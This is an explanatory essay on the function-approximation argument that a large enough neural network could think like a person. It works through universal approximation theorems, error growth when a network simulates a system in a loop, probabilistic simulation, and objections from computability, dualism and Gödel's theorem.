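# Could a large enough neural network reproduce human thinking? The function-approximation argument and the simulated person

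## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

The function-approximation argument is an argument in the philosophy of mind that a large enough artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, could think as a person thinks. In its simplest form, it starts from the premise that some rule connects what happens to a person with how the person responds. Neural networks can approximate a very wide range of rules as closely as one likes. So some network, possibly an absurdly large one, would respond just as the person does, and anything that responds to everything as a thinking person would is itself thinking.

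A second form of the argument begins with physics. A person's body and brain change from one moment to the next according to natural law. If a network can approximate that change over one short moment, then applying it repeatedly would simulate a person for a morning, or a lifetime. Supporters conclude that this network would think too.

Both forms sound almost too quick. Judging them takes some vocabulary, most of it from mathematics and engineering.

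### Functions and networks

A function is a rule that assigns one output to each input. Squaring a number is a function, and so is the rule that gives the day of the week for a date. A list of inputs with their outputs is also a function, even without a formula, provided that no input appears with two different outputs.

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it. In *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, a course for physicists, Halverson (2026) writes it as φ_θ(x), where x is the input (a list of numbers) and θ stands for all the adjustable numbers, or weights. In the simplest design, the input goes to a layer of units. Each unit multiplies every input number by its own weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed, bent curve, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of the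 units' outputs. Without the bend, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum of its inputs, which can represent only straight-line relationships. Engineers usually stack many layers. In a feedforward network, signals pass through the layers once, from input to output, while a recurrent network feeds its results back into itself.

Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and a collection of examples, each of which pairs an input with the output that the engineers want. A measure called the loss gives the network's total error, commonly

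loss = Σ (network's output − desired output)²

with the sum running over all the examples. A procedure called gradient descent then nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The function or data that the network has to match is its training target.

A function approximator is any adjustable formula that one can tune to come close to a given function. Neural networks are one kind, and they figure in this argument because of the universal approximation theorem. According to the theorem, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs, some network comes as close as one likes. Halverson points out that the theorem does not specify how many units that network needs or how to find its weights.

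### A pendulum in a loop

The physical form of the argument also needs the ideas of a state and a transition function, and a pendulum illustrates both. The state of a system is the full list of quantities that describe it at one moment, at a chosen level of detail. For a pendulum with nothing pushing it, Clarkson University's *Dynamical Systems* (2019) gives two quantities, the angle and the angular velocity. The angular velocity is here called the speed, and it is positive in one direction and negative in the other. The angle alone is not enough, because a photograph of a pendulum shows where the bob is but not which way it is moving.

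Write θ for the angle and ω for the speed. The laws of motion, as Caltech's *The Language of Dynamical Systems* sets them out, are then

dθ/dt = ω  and  dω/dt = −(g/l) sin θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l the pendulum's length. These give the rates at which the two numbers change. A transition function gives the result: it takes the state now to the state a moment later. For a pendulum one metre long and a moment of 0.1 seconds, a crude version is

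new θ = θ + 0.1 ω  and  new ω = ω − 0.981 sin θ.

It is crude because both rates shift a little during the tenth of a second. Cutting that interval into finer pieces gives more accurate values, such as these (angles in radians, where 0.5 is about 29 degrees, and speeds in radians per second):

| Angle now | Speed now | Angle 0.1 s later | Speed 0.1 s later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.477 | −0.464 |
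| 0.477 | −0.464 | 0.409 | −0.887 |
| 0.409 | −0.887 | 0.302 | −1.230 |
| 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.575 | 0.494 |

The first three rows follow a pendulum released from rest as it falls towards the middle, and each row's result is the next row's starting point. The last row starts at the same angle as the first but with a different speed, and the pendulum moves the other way.

A network can take the place of the table. In *A Novel Neural Filter to Improve Accuracy of Neural Network Models*, Oveissi, Rozario and Goel (2024) picked 15,000 pendulum states at random, with angles up to a quarter turn either side of the bottom, and used the equations to compute the state that would follow each one 0.1 seconds later. They trained a very small network on four fifths of these pairs and kept the rest to check it. The network had two inputs, one hidden layer of ten units and two outputs, with 52 adjustable numbers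 in total. They then gave it a starting state and repeatedly fed its output back in as the next input.

This is a simulation in the sense the argument requires, a computation whose successive states stand for the successive states of something else. The network started from the correct state and worked for a while, but its predictions then drifted further and further from the true motion because every input after the first step was one of its own slightly wrong outputs. Oveissi and colleagues stopped the drift by correcting the network at each step with a measurement of the real pendulum. A simulated person meant to run alone would have no original to measure for such corrections.

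The error grows faster in some networks than in others, and accuracy on a single step is a poor guide to how fast. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *History-informed Lagrangian Neural Networks*, gave several networks eight successive positions of a pendulum and had them predict the next 32 steps, or 1.6 seconds. A network with the form of the laws of mechanics built into it had a mean squared error of about 0.002 after one step and 0.483 after the last. The team's own design had a much larger error after one step, 0.061, but a smaller one after the last, 0.271. This task was harder than that of Oveissi and colleagues because the networks had to infer the pendulum's speed. One way to slow the growth of error, described in *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (2025), is to feed the network its own predictions during training, so that the transition function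 it learns still works when its input is slightly wrong.

### The two versions

If we replace the pendulum with a person, the state becomes a far longer list, perhaps of the voltage and chemistry of every nerve cell, or of the position and motion of every molecule. The transition function must also take as inputs the things that reach a person from outside, such as light, sound, food and other people's remarks.

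The behaviour version of the argument ignores most of that list and looks only at what the person does:

- B1. A person's responses are a function of the inputs that reach them now and of their history.
- B2. A large enough neural network can approximate that function as closely as one likes.
- B3. Whatever responds in that way is thinking.
- Therefore a large enough neural network would think.

The physical version keeps the insides:

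- P1. The state of a person's body and brain, together with what reaches it from the surroundings, fixes the next state, or at least the probabilities of the possible next states.
- P2. A large enough neural network can approximate that transition function as closely as one likes.
- P3. Run in a loop, the network follows the whole person through time.
- P4. Whatever does that is thinking.
- Therefore a large enough neural network, run in a loop, would think.

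B1 mentions history because a person answers the same question differently on different days. P1 doesn't need to, because the past affects a person only through the traces it has left in their present state, just as a pendulum's next position depends on how it is moving now and not on who pushed it an hour ago. P1 mentions probabilities to allow for chance in nature. If the brain involves real chance, the network would have to approximate the odds and then draw from them, and the loop would follow a life the person could have led, though not necessarily the one they do lead.

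The last premise of each version is about thinking, which here means reasoning, understanding and solving problems. Consciousness is a separate matter. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. Many people accept the conclusion for thinking but reject it, or suspend judgment, for consciousness. So even if an argument shows that a network could prove theorems and converse as a person does, it may leave open whether the network feels anything.

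### Where the argument comes from

The behaviour version is older than the current interest in neural networks. In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland described an early form of it in a *Scientific American* article, excerpted at length in MIT's course notes *Could a machine think?* (2015). They traced it to two results in the theory of computation. Church's thesis holds that if a rote procedure can work out a function in finite time, then a finite set of operations, applied repeatedly to their own results, can compute it. Alan Turing showed that one very simple kind of symbol-manipulating machine can compute every such function. The Churchlands conceded that nobody has identified the function behind a conscious person's behaviour, but they wrote that the two results "assure us" that a suitable machine could compute it. On this reasoning, AI researchers only had to identify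 the function and write the program.

The Churchlands were reporting the reasoning behind classical AI, but they thought the prospects of program-writing AI were poor. They put their hopes in machines built more like brains, with many simple units working in parallel. They also rejected B3. They thought matching a person's outputs was not sufficient for conscious intelligence, because it matters how a machine gets from input to output. In their summary, the unknown function is only "presumably effective", meaning that some rote procedure could work it out. The modern version instead assumes that the function is continuous, and it replaces the programmer with a training process, which requires examples of the function but doesn't require anyone to understand it.

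The physical version closely resembles the emulation argument that the philosopher David Chalmers makes in *The Singularity* (2010). Chalmers uses "emulation" to mean a simulation of internal processes detailed enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument has three premises: the human brain is a machine; we will be able to emulate this machine before long, meaning within centuries; and if we emulate it, there will be AI, which Chalmers defines as artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. Chalmers concludes that there will be AI before long unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it.

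Chalmers supports the first premise with the biological observation that every organ, including the brain, appears to be a system of law-governed parts interacting in law-governed ways. For the second, he relies on the claim that a simulation can follow microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and on the steady progress of science. The third is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence here wholly by behaviour. The emulation argument is therefore a hybrid in which the brain's internal workings are copied, as in the physical version, but only the outputs have to match. Chalmers also holds the stronger view that a system which duplicates our internal computational structure as well as our outputs would duplicate the important internal aspects of mind, including consciousness, but he defends that view separately and the emulation argument does not depend on it.

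### Who uses it now

Supporters still use the argument, mostly in informal debate. *Memetic Judo #3*, a forum essay from the summer of 2023, offers a "Functional Brain Argument" against people who dismiss language models as parrots. Its premises are that humans are general intelligences, that the brain is a physical system, and that mathematical functions or algorithms can approximate the behaviour of any physical system. The essay concludes that there must be functions that "are (or behave like) general intelligences". It adds that large enough neural networks can approximate arbitrary functions, so a network could in principle be generally intelligent. The bracketed words matter because a reader can accept that a function behaves like a general intelligence without accepting that it is one. B3 is the premise that would link the two claims.

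The essay suggests answering doubters by separating intelligence from consciousness and asking why proving theorems or winning strategy games should require feelings. In the discussion below the essay, one critic objected that a language model is a particular type of network, and what is true of networks in general isn't necessarily true of that type, just as a limited programming language can't do everything its hardware can.

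On Hacker News in November 2025, the commenter triclops200 argued that if one could fix a person's physical configuration at an instant, one could in principle map every input to an action. Asked what use there is in a claim about something so unfeasible, triclops200 compared it to saying that cars could drive from Mexico to Europe if there were a bridge, which is true of cars whatever the bridge would cost. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever made a much shorter, related argument in a 2025 address in Toronto, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*. Sutskever said that the brain is a biological computer and asked why a digital one couldn't do the same things.

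Some supporters extend the argument to consciousness. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences*, another forum post, claims that a program trained to predict human text will, in the limit, stop memorising surface patterns and learn the function that generated the text. The post identifies this function with the brain's language networks. This claim is stronger than B2 because it requires training on outputs alone to recover the workings that produced them, even though very different workings can produce the same outputs.

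Critics have responded to the argument directly. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, calls neural networks "static function approximators" and holds that no increase in scale would give them genuine understanding, because the approximation theorem addresses the wrong level of abstraction. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that human-level machine intelligence is impossible. They present both versions of the argument as the main theoretical replies to their thesis and reject them.

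### Which premise each objection attacks

Opponents of the function-approximation argument can be sorted by the premise they deny, as Chalmers does for the emulation argument. Someone who thinks the mind is more than the physical body denies P1. The philosopher J. R. Lucas holds a related view, having argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose can accept P1 but denies P2, because he holds that the brain relies on physical processes that no algorithm reproduces. Chalmers replies to Penrose that engineers might build an artificial system that uses those same processes. A defender of the function-approximation argument cannot give this reply, because that argument is about neural networks running on ordinary computers.

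The objection that a "large enough" network may be impossible to build also concerns B2 and P2, but it doesn't show that either is false. The objection from the unknown training target is that even if suitable weights exist, nobody could find them, because nobody has the function, or enough examples of it, to train on. Landgrebe and Smith make this objection, and they also doubt B1 because they question whether human behaviour comes from any stable function. Errors that grow in the loop, as they did for the pendulum, are a problem for P3.

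The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argue that even a successful emulation of the brain might have no mind, which is an objection to B3 and P4. Chalmers can set this objection aside because he measures intelligence by behaviour, but that doesn't help anyone who wants to conclude that the network really thinks. It is also unclear how anyone could know that the two premises are true, since the usual support for them is a thought experiment in which people imagine the finished machine and report that it would surely be thinking, or surely would not.

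## What does the universal approximation theorem prove?

B2 and P2, the premises that a large enough network can approximate a person's responses or a person's physical change, both rest on the universal approximation theorem. Several groups proved versions of it at about the same time. One of the best known comes from Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, and concerns networks with a single hidden layer. In today's usual letters, such a network computes

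G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here x is the input, a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, and N is the number of hidden units. Unit number j has its own list of n weights, w_j. The unit computes the weighted sum w_j·x of the inputs and adds a constant, b_j. The bend, σ (sigma), is the same curve for every unit. Cybenko allows any continuous curve that levels off at 0 on the far left and at 1 on the far right. The unit's result has weight a_j in the output.

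Now take any continuous function f of x, and any tolerance ε (epsilon) above zero, however small. According to the theorem, there is some N, and some choice of all the weights and constants, for which

|G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every allowed x.

This is a strong result because "for every" includes the worst input, not just the average one. It also extends to functions with many outputs, although f has only one here. A function with a thousand outputs can be treated as a thousand functions with one output each, and their networks can run side by side.

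Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved the same for any σ that climbs from 0 to 1 without ever falling, even in jumps. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, showed that, leaving aside some very badly behaved curves, the theorem holds if and only if σ is not a polynomial, meaning a sum of powers such as 3t² − t + 2. A cubic σ fails, for example, because every unit then outputs a cubic or something simpler, and a sum of cubics is never more than a cubic, however many units there are. The constants b_j matter too. If σ is a sine wave and there are no constants, every network's graph has the same symmetry as the sine wave, so no network comes close to a cosine.

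### Steps, bumps and curves

The reason the theorem holds can be explained briefly for a network with one input. The chapter *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, in the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, starts from the S-shaped curve σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A large weight makes the curve very steep. For example, a unit with a weight of 1,000 and a constant of −300 outputs about 0.00005 at x = 0.29 and about 0.99995 at x = 0.31, which is practically a step at 0.3. Changing the constant moves the step left or right.

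Two steps make a bump. Subtracting a step at 0.6 from a step at 0.4 and multiplying the result by 0.8 gives an output that is 0.8 between those two points and practically zero everywhere else.

To build a curve from bumps, we can cut the range of inputs into narrow strips and give each strip a bump as high as f is in the middle of that strip. Since f is continuous, it hardly changes within a strip that is narrow enough, so the bump's height is close to f across the whole strip. At the border between two strips, the output moves from one height to the next, but it stays close to f because the two heights are close.

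The pendulum example shows how many units this construction can take. The pendulum's crude transition function contained the term 0.981 sin θ, which changes by at most 0.981 per radian, so within a strip 0.02 radians wide it differs from its middle value by less than 0.01. Covering angles up to a quarter turn either side of zero takes 158 such strips, or 316 units at two per strip. This is a wasteful way to build a network (Oveissi and colleagues used ten units for their whole pendulum), but it shows that a network with the required accuracy exists.

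With two inputs, adding a bump along one input to a bump along the other gives a tower with four long arms, each half as high as the tower. A second layer of units can cut away everything below three quarters of the tower's height. Towers can then tile the plane as bumps tiled the line. The same method works with any number of inputs.

Cybenko proved the theorem for networks with one hidden layer by contradiction. Suppose that networks could not approximate some continuous function as closely as we like. Standard theorems then imply that we can assign positive and negative weights, not all zero, to the points of the input cube so that the weighted outputs of every possible unit add up to zero. But a unit can be made arbitrarily close to a step function, so the weights must also add up to zero over the part of the cube on either side of any flat cut. Cybenko showed that only weights that are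 zero everywhere do this, which is a contradiction. The proof shows that a suitable network exists but does not construct one.

### What the theorem takes for granted

In the theorem, the network is chosen after the function and the tolerance are fixed, so a different function or a smaller tolerance may need a different network.

The number of inputs must also stay fixed. This suits the physical version of the argument, where the state is a list of a set length, but it suits the behaviour version less well, because one input is the person's history, which gets longer every second. A defender could limit the history to, say, 120 years and leave the unused places blank, or could use networks that take sequences as input. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has its own universal approximation theorem, which Halverson credits to Yun and colleagues. It covers continuous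 functions that turn one sequence into another.

That partly answers the critic of *Memetic Judo #3* who objected that what is true of networks in general may not be true of language models. But Halverson also notes that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed number of calculations one after another in a single pass, so it can't solve some problems that need a long chain of steps unless it writes down intermediate results and reads them back.

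Continuity means that f has no sudden jumps. Human decisions do seem to jump, since people say yes or no and turn left or right. A continuous network cannot match a jump from 0 to 1 everywhere, and somewhere near the jump its error must be about a half or more. But Cybenko showed that a network can sort inputs into categories correctly except on a set whose total volume is as small as one likes. Hornik and colleagues proved a similar result for practically any function, continuous or not, in which the inputs that the network gets badly wrong occur as rarely as one likes. So a network might be wrong when the person is close to switching from one decision to another, and right nearly everywhere else.

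The set of inputs must be compact, which Augustine (2024), in *A Survey on Universal Approximation Theorems*, defines as closed and bounded. Bounded means that the set fits inside a finite box, and closed means that it includes its own edge. A network built from S-shaped curves has a maximum output, so it cannot keep up with a function that grows without limit. On the numbers between 0 and 1, excluding 0 itself, 1/x grows without limit as x approaches the missing edge. On the set of all numbers, which is closed but not bounded, even the function that returns x grows without limit. For a living person this condition looks easy to meet, since body temperature and the voltages of nerve cells stay within narrow ranges. But the theorem guarantees nothing outside the chosen set, so if small errors ever carry a simulated person out of it, the network's next output could be anything.

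Cybenko says his paper addresses only whether an approximating network exists. It does not establish how many terms simulating a person would take, or whether training could find the right weights. He suspects that the great majority of approximation problems will need "astronomical numbers of terms". Hornik and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that any failure in practice must come from inadequate learning, too few units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. Any of these could be a serious obstacle to simulating a person.

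### Polynomials and tables do it too

Augustine's survey traces this property back to 1885, when Karl Weierstrass proved that polynomials can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a closed interval. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give the version for many inputs and call any collection of functions that can do this a "universal approximator". Polynomials qualify even though Leshno and colleagues ruled them out as the bend in a network, because Weierstrass could use powers as high as he needed, while a network with a polynomial bend can never go above a fixed power.

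A plain lookup table is also a universal approximator. It stores the value of f at each point of a fine grid over the inputs and, for any input, returns the value at the nearest grid point. This works for the same reason the strips did. The step-and-bump network is practically a table, as *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* acknowledges. Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), in *Neural network models and deep learning*, make the same comparison for networks with one hidden layer, which have to piece a function together bit by bit. Hornik and colleagues even prove that a network with n hidden units can exactly reproduce any list of n input-output pairs, including one whose outputs are random digits.

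The premises of the behaviour version of the function-approximation argument are therefore just as well supported if "polynomial" replaces "neural network" throughout, which leads to the awkward conclusion that a large enough polynomial would think. A supporter can accept this, because B3 concerns only the responses, not what produces them. But the supporter cannot cite the theorem as evidence that neural networks, with their loose resemblance to brains, are specially suited to thinking. Engineers have other reasons for preferring neural networks. Kriegeskorte and Golan point out, for instance, that a deep network can reuse the results of its early layers many times, so it can capture many natural functions with fewer units.

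Neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs to any desired accuracy. This answers one objection, that a person's responses might form a continuous function too intricate for any network to reproduce.

### From one step to many

The physical version needs more than a single accurate step, because the network has to run in a loop. Recurrent networks also have universality theorems. *Learning Stochastic Dynamics with Statistics-Informed Neural Network* (2022) reviews one by Schäfer and Zimmermann for systems that change in discrete steps and receive outside inputs. Given the same inputs, some recurrent network will match such a system's outputs as closely as one likes, but its internal state may be quite different from the system's. So if the outputs are a person's words and movements, the theorem supports only the behaviour version. It would support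 the physical version only if the outputs included the person's entire state.

A second theorem, by Funahashi and Nakamura, covers systems that change continuously, like the pendulum. *Synthesis of recurrent neural networks for dynamical system simulation* (Trischler and D'Eleuterio, 2015) presents the result. If a system stays within a closed, bounded region for a finite time, then for any chosen tolerance, some recurrent network will stay within that tolerance of the system throughout that time. The original theorem covered systems without outside influences, and Chow and Li later extended it to systems that respond to them, as a person does.

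The result is limited to a finite time because errors build up. Bishop (2022), in *Universal Time-Uniform Trajectory Approximation for Random Dynamical Systems with Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore distinguishes approximating the rule for one step from approximating the whole path produced by repeating it. A short calculation relates the error in one step to the error over the whole path.

Suppose that on every single step the network's result is within ε of the true one. Suppose also that one step of the true system stretches the gap between two states by a factor of at most L. If L is 1.01, for example, two states that differ slightly now will differ by at most 1% more a step later. Start the network in exactly the right state. After one step its error is at most ε. On the second step the old error stretches to at most Lε, and the network adds a new error of at most ε. On the third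 step all of that stretches again, and so on. After T steps the total is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

The right-hand side doesn't apply when L is exactly 1, but then every term in the bracket is 1 and the total is simply εT. With an error of one millionth per step, the limits are as follows:

| Steps | L = 0.99 | L = 1 | L = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000096 | 0.00001 | 0.0000105 |
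| 100 | 0.000063 | 0.0001 | 0.00017 |
| 500 | 0.000099 | 0.0005 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2.1 |

If the quantities in the state range from 0 to 1, an error limit of 2.1 is larger than the whole range, so it doesn't ensure any accuracy. If each step represents a millisecond, the limit is already this loose after one second.

The theorem allows any tolerance, so a defender can ask for a smaller one. To keep the error below 0.001 for those 1,000 steps, ε has to be about 2,000 times smaller. For a whole day of millisecond steps, it would have to be a decimal with some 373,000 zeros after the point. P3 still holds as a statement about what exists, but it requires an accuracy that has no physical meaning.

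The 1.01 is only an illustration, and the formula gives an upper limit, not a forecast. Trischler and D'Eleuterio found that their networks did much better in practice than the corresponding limit for continuous time, which also grows exponentially. In a chaotic system, however, small differences do grow exponentially until they are as large as the system's whole range of behaviour, and no network design can prevent this.

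Where L is below 1, each step shrinks the earlier errors, so the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the loop runs. Bishop proves a more general result, in which the system only has to shrink differences on average. In one example, chance decides which of two rules applies at each step. Each rule stretches differences by a ninth in one direction and halves them in the other. Either rule alone would let some errors grow forever, but over two random steps the average difference shrinks by at least a tenth. For systems that shrink differences on average, some finite network stays within the chosen tolerance for all time (on average over the chance events), as long as the odds behind the random inputs don't change.

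Bishop also tested this with a network of six hidden units. It learned a random process from sequences only 50 steps long, then ran for 10,000 steps without its error building up.

Parts of a person plausibly work like this. A body that gets too warm sweats until it cools down, and a walker who stumbles regains balance. But a chance remark can change the course of a career, so other parts plausibly work differently.

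### One exact future, or a likely one

All of this concerns a network that has to follow one particular future, moment by moment. The argument probably doesn't require that. Similarly, nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year, but a good computer model can still simulate the right kind of rain, about as often as Paris gets it.

If people are as sensitive to small changes as weather is, a person who had sneezed at breakfast might have had an afternoon that differed in many small ways, but they would still have been the same person and still have been thinking. If a network's behavior departs from what the person actually goes on to do but is just as much in character, the network has failed to predict the person. That doesn't obviously mean it has failed to think, which is all P4 requires of it.

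A picture in Bishop's paper illustrates the difference. A point on a sheet of paper moves repeatedly by one of four simple rules, picked at random each time. After 100,000 moves, the marks form the shape of a fern. In a second run with new random picks, the point visits different places in a different order, but the same fern appears. Mathematicians call the stable pattern behind it an invariant measure, which gives the long-run share of time the point spends in each region.

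Accuracy on each step does not ensure the right pattern in the long run. The rules "stay where you are" and "add one millionth" differ by a millionth on every step, which matches the accuracy of the network in the table. After ten million steps, the second rule has moved the value by 10, while the first has left it unchanged. A simulated person could drift in the same way, through tiny errors, into a condition that no living person has ever been in. Bishop's result rules this out for systems that shrink differences on average, but the universal approximation theorem alone does not do so for chaotic ones.

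A person also has no settled long-run pattern to match, because people grow up, learn, age and die. A more sensible standard is to match the probability of each thing the person might do over the next hour or year.

### How a network handles chance

A network is a function and always gives the same output for the same input, so using one to model probabilistic behaviour takes some care. Hornik and colleagues list the lack of a deterministic relation among the causes of failure for this reason. If someone passes a lamppost on the left half the time and on the right the other half, a network trained to minimise squared error will predict the average of the two paths, which leads into the lamppost.

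One solution, which Bishop uses, is to give the network a new random number as an extra input at each step. All the randomness comes from that number, so the rule stays fixed and approximating it is the same kind of task as before.

The other solution is for the network to output the odds. It gives each possible outcome a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of outcome i = e^(score i) / (sum of e^(score) over all outcomes)

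Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A random draw then picks the outcome. Language models choose their next word, or piece of a word, this way. The theorem still applies because the probabilities are an ordinary function of the state, even though the outcome is random. If the probabilities change continuously with the state, some network can approximate them as closely as desired.

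Errors also add up differently when the goal is to match probabilities. Suppose that each step has finitely many possible results, and that the network's probability for any group of them is wrong by at most δ (delta). Suppose also that the person and the network run side by side, with their random draws arranged to agree as often as the probabilities allow. On any one step, they diverge with a probability of at most δ. Until they do, they are in exactly the same state, so there is no earlier error to amplify. After T steps, the network's probability for any set of possible futures is therefore wrong by at most Tδ.

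The error bound no longer includes the factor L. If δ is one in a million, the error after 1,000 steps is at most one in a thousand. For a day of millisecond steps, a δ of one in ten billion keeps the error below 1%, whereas following the exact path required a δ with 373,000 zeros after the decimal point.

This works only if chance enters at each step strongly enough to blur the network's small mistakes. If the brain is deterministic, each exact state has one successor, with a probability of 100%, and a network that predicts a slightly different state gets the odds completely wrong. The factor L then applies again, and a defender who wants to say that the network behaves as the person might well have behaved must find another way to define "might".

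## Is a person the kind of system a computation can follow?

A function is computable if some finite program can take any input and work out the output to any desired accuracy. Most familiar functions are computable. The best-known exception is the halting problem. Some programs eventually stop while others run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Running the program and waiting doesn't settle the question, since a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow.

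If a person changed from moment to moment by a rule like that, P2 would seem doubtful, because the networks in the argument run on ordinary computers. Whether any physical system follows such a rule is a question about physics.

### Deutsch's principle

The Churchlands' version of the argument appealed to Church's thesis. But Copeland and Shagrir point out in *Physical Computability Theses* that Church and Turing used "computation" to mean the work of human clerks who followed rules by rote. A brain that is growing or recovering from a fever isn't following written rules, so the thesis doesn't establish whether a computer could simulate it.

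Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed in its place the physical claim that some universal computing machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Finitely realisable systems include any object one could experiment on. Working by finite means requires that only a finite part of the machine changes at each step, under a rule that one can write down in full. A simulation is perfect if no one could distinguish the machine from the real system, even statistically, by experimenting on the inputs and outputs. Physicists and philosophers now call Deutsch's claim the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle.

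Ordinary computers fail this strict test in classical physics. A pendulum's angle can take any value in a continuous range, and there are more such values than finite inputs, so a computer can only approximate the pendulum. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and proved that it could perfectly simulate any quantum system with a finite-dimensional state space, roughly one with a finite number of states that a measurement could tell apart.

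Quantum computers are faster than ordinary ones at some tasks, but they don't compute any additional functions. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains, although the time needed grows exponentially. So if a quantum computer could follow a person, an ordinary computer could too, though it may take an absurdly long time.

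The function-approximation argument also does not require a perfect simulation. It needs only what Copeland and Shagrir call the bold thesis, that a universal Turing machine (an idealised ordinary computer with unlimited memory) can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy.

*Quantum gravity computers* cites successful everyday simulations, such as those of cars in wind tunnels and of bridges before they are built, as evidence for Deutsch's principle. These successes do support the principle, but they involve systems whose laws engineers could already write as computable equations. Deutsch regards the principle as empirical, like the conservation of energy. A physical device that solves the halting problem is logically possible, and he concludes that whether the principle holds in nature "must remain open". Copeland and Shagrir likewise conclude that it is an open question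 whether the bold thesis is true.

The known candidates for physical processes that a computation can't follow seem remote from brains. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the wave equation can lead from computable starting conditions to results that are not computable. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky replied, in a passage that Copeland and Shagrir quote, that such starting conditions are too contrived to arise naturally, and that physics is never precise beyond a few decimal digits. Randomness is a more ordinary candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that if atoms decay by pure chance, an endless record of the decays is almost certainly not computable. But a simulation of a person doesn't have to reproduce the exact sequence of random events, as long as they occur with the right probabilities.

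### From the principle to the brain

Landgrebe and Smith, who reject the argument from Deutsch's principle to the brain, set it out in three steps:

1. The human brain is a finitely realisable physical system.
2. It changes according to physical law. In quantum mechanics, the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) takes the state of a closed system now to its state a time t later. H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies of the system's parts and of their interactions, and ħ is a constant of nature.
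3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change to any accuracy.

U(t) is a transition function, and the physics behind its equation is well tested. The third step relies on a conjecture, and the argument also makes two idealisations.

One is the closed system, but a living brain takes in oxygen, sugar, light and conversation. Deutsch argues that no real system is closed, because isolating it completely would mean cooling its links with the surroundings to absolute zero. His proof allows for this by treating the surroundings as a heat bath that disturbs the system at random. So a defender can drop the closed-system equation and keep the argument, and P1 already includes whatever reaches the person from outside.

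The other idealisation is that the starting state is known. Landgrebe and Smith put the number of interacting particles at roughly 10²⁶ and object that nobody could measure the particles' state or write down H. They claim that we cannot obtain the models we would need, not that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if we knew them. A suitable network may still exist, because the brain is in some state even if nobody knows which one.

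Some dualists reject P1. René Descartes held that an immaterial soul acts on the body through the brain. If so, a person's physical state and surroundings don't determine what happens next, or even the odds, and P1 is false. A defender could try adding the soul's state to the list of quantities, but a dualist can answer that a soul has no state that numbers could describe. Nobody has followed a whole human brain closely enough to rule out a soul's influence by observation. The case against it rests on the success of physics and biology elsewhere, which convinces many people but need not convince a committed dualist. Dualists who hold that the non-physical mind has no effect on the body can accept P1 and object to P4 instead.

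### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The best-known argument that human thought is not computable rests on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. According to the theorem, for every system of formal rules that can express basic arithmetic and never proves a contradiction, there is a true statement of arithmetic that the system cannot prove. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that every machine is such a system in physical form, that we can see the truth of the statement it cannot prove, and that no machine is therefore an adequate model of the mind.

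Penrose later gave a version based on the halting problem, which J. Mark Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, sets out in detail. (This is not the Bishop who studied recurrent networks.) Suppose that a program, A, contains every method mathematicians have for showing that a computation never stops. Make a numbered list of all the computations that take one whole number as input. Given the numbers p and n, A looks for a demonstration that computation p never stops on input n, and A itself stops only if it finds one. Suppose also that A is sound, meaning that it never reaches a false conclusion. Then:

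1. Give A the same number twice, so that it examines what computation n does on input n. A's run now depends on a single number, so it is itself one of the computations on the list. Call it number k.
2. Let n be k. A is now examining what computation k does on input k, which is the very run that A is carrying out.
3. If this run stopped, A would have shown that it never stops. A sound program cannot do that, so the run never stops.
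4. A therefore never finds a demonstration of this fact, but we have just given one.

Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not establish truths by any procedure that they could know to be sound.

The weak point is the assumption that A is sound. Steps 1 to 3 show that *if* A is sound, the run never stops, and a computer can derive this conditional as well as we can. To conclude that the run never stops, the mathematician has to know that A is sound. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) presents the objection as resting on people's ability to see that many formal systems are consistent. But seeing this for a short list of axioms is very different from seeing it for a program that might be billions of numbers long and describes all of human mathematical ability. Penrose's conclusion allows for a program that is sound even though nobody could know that it is.

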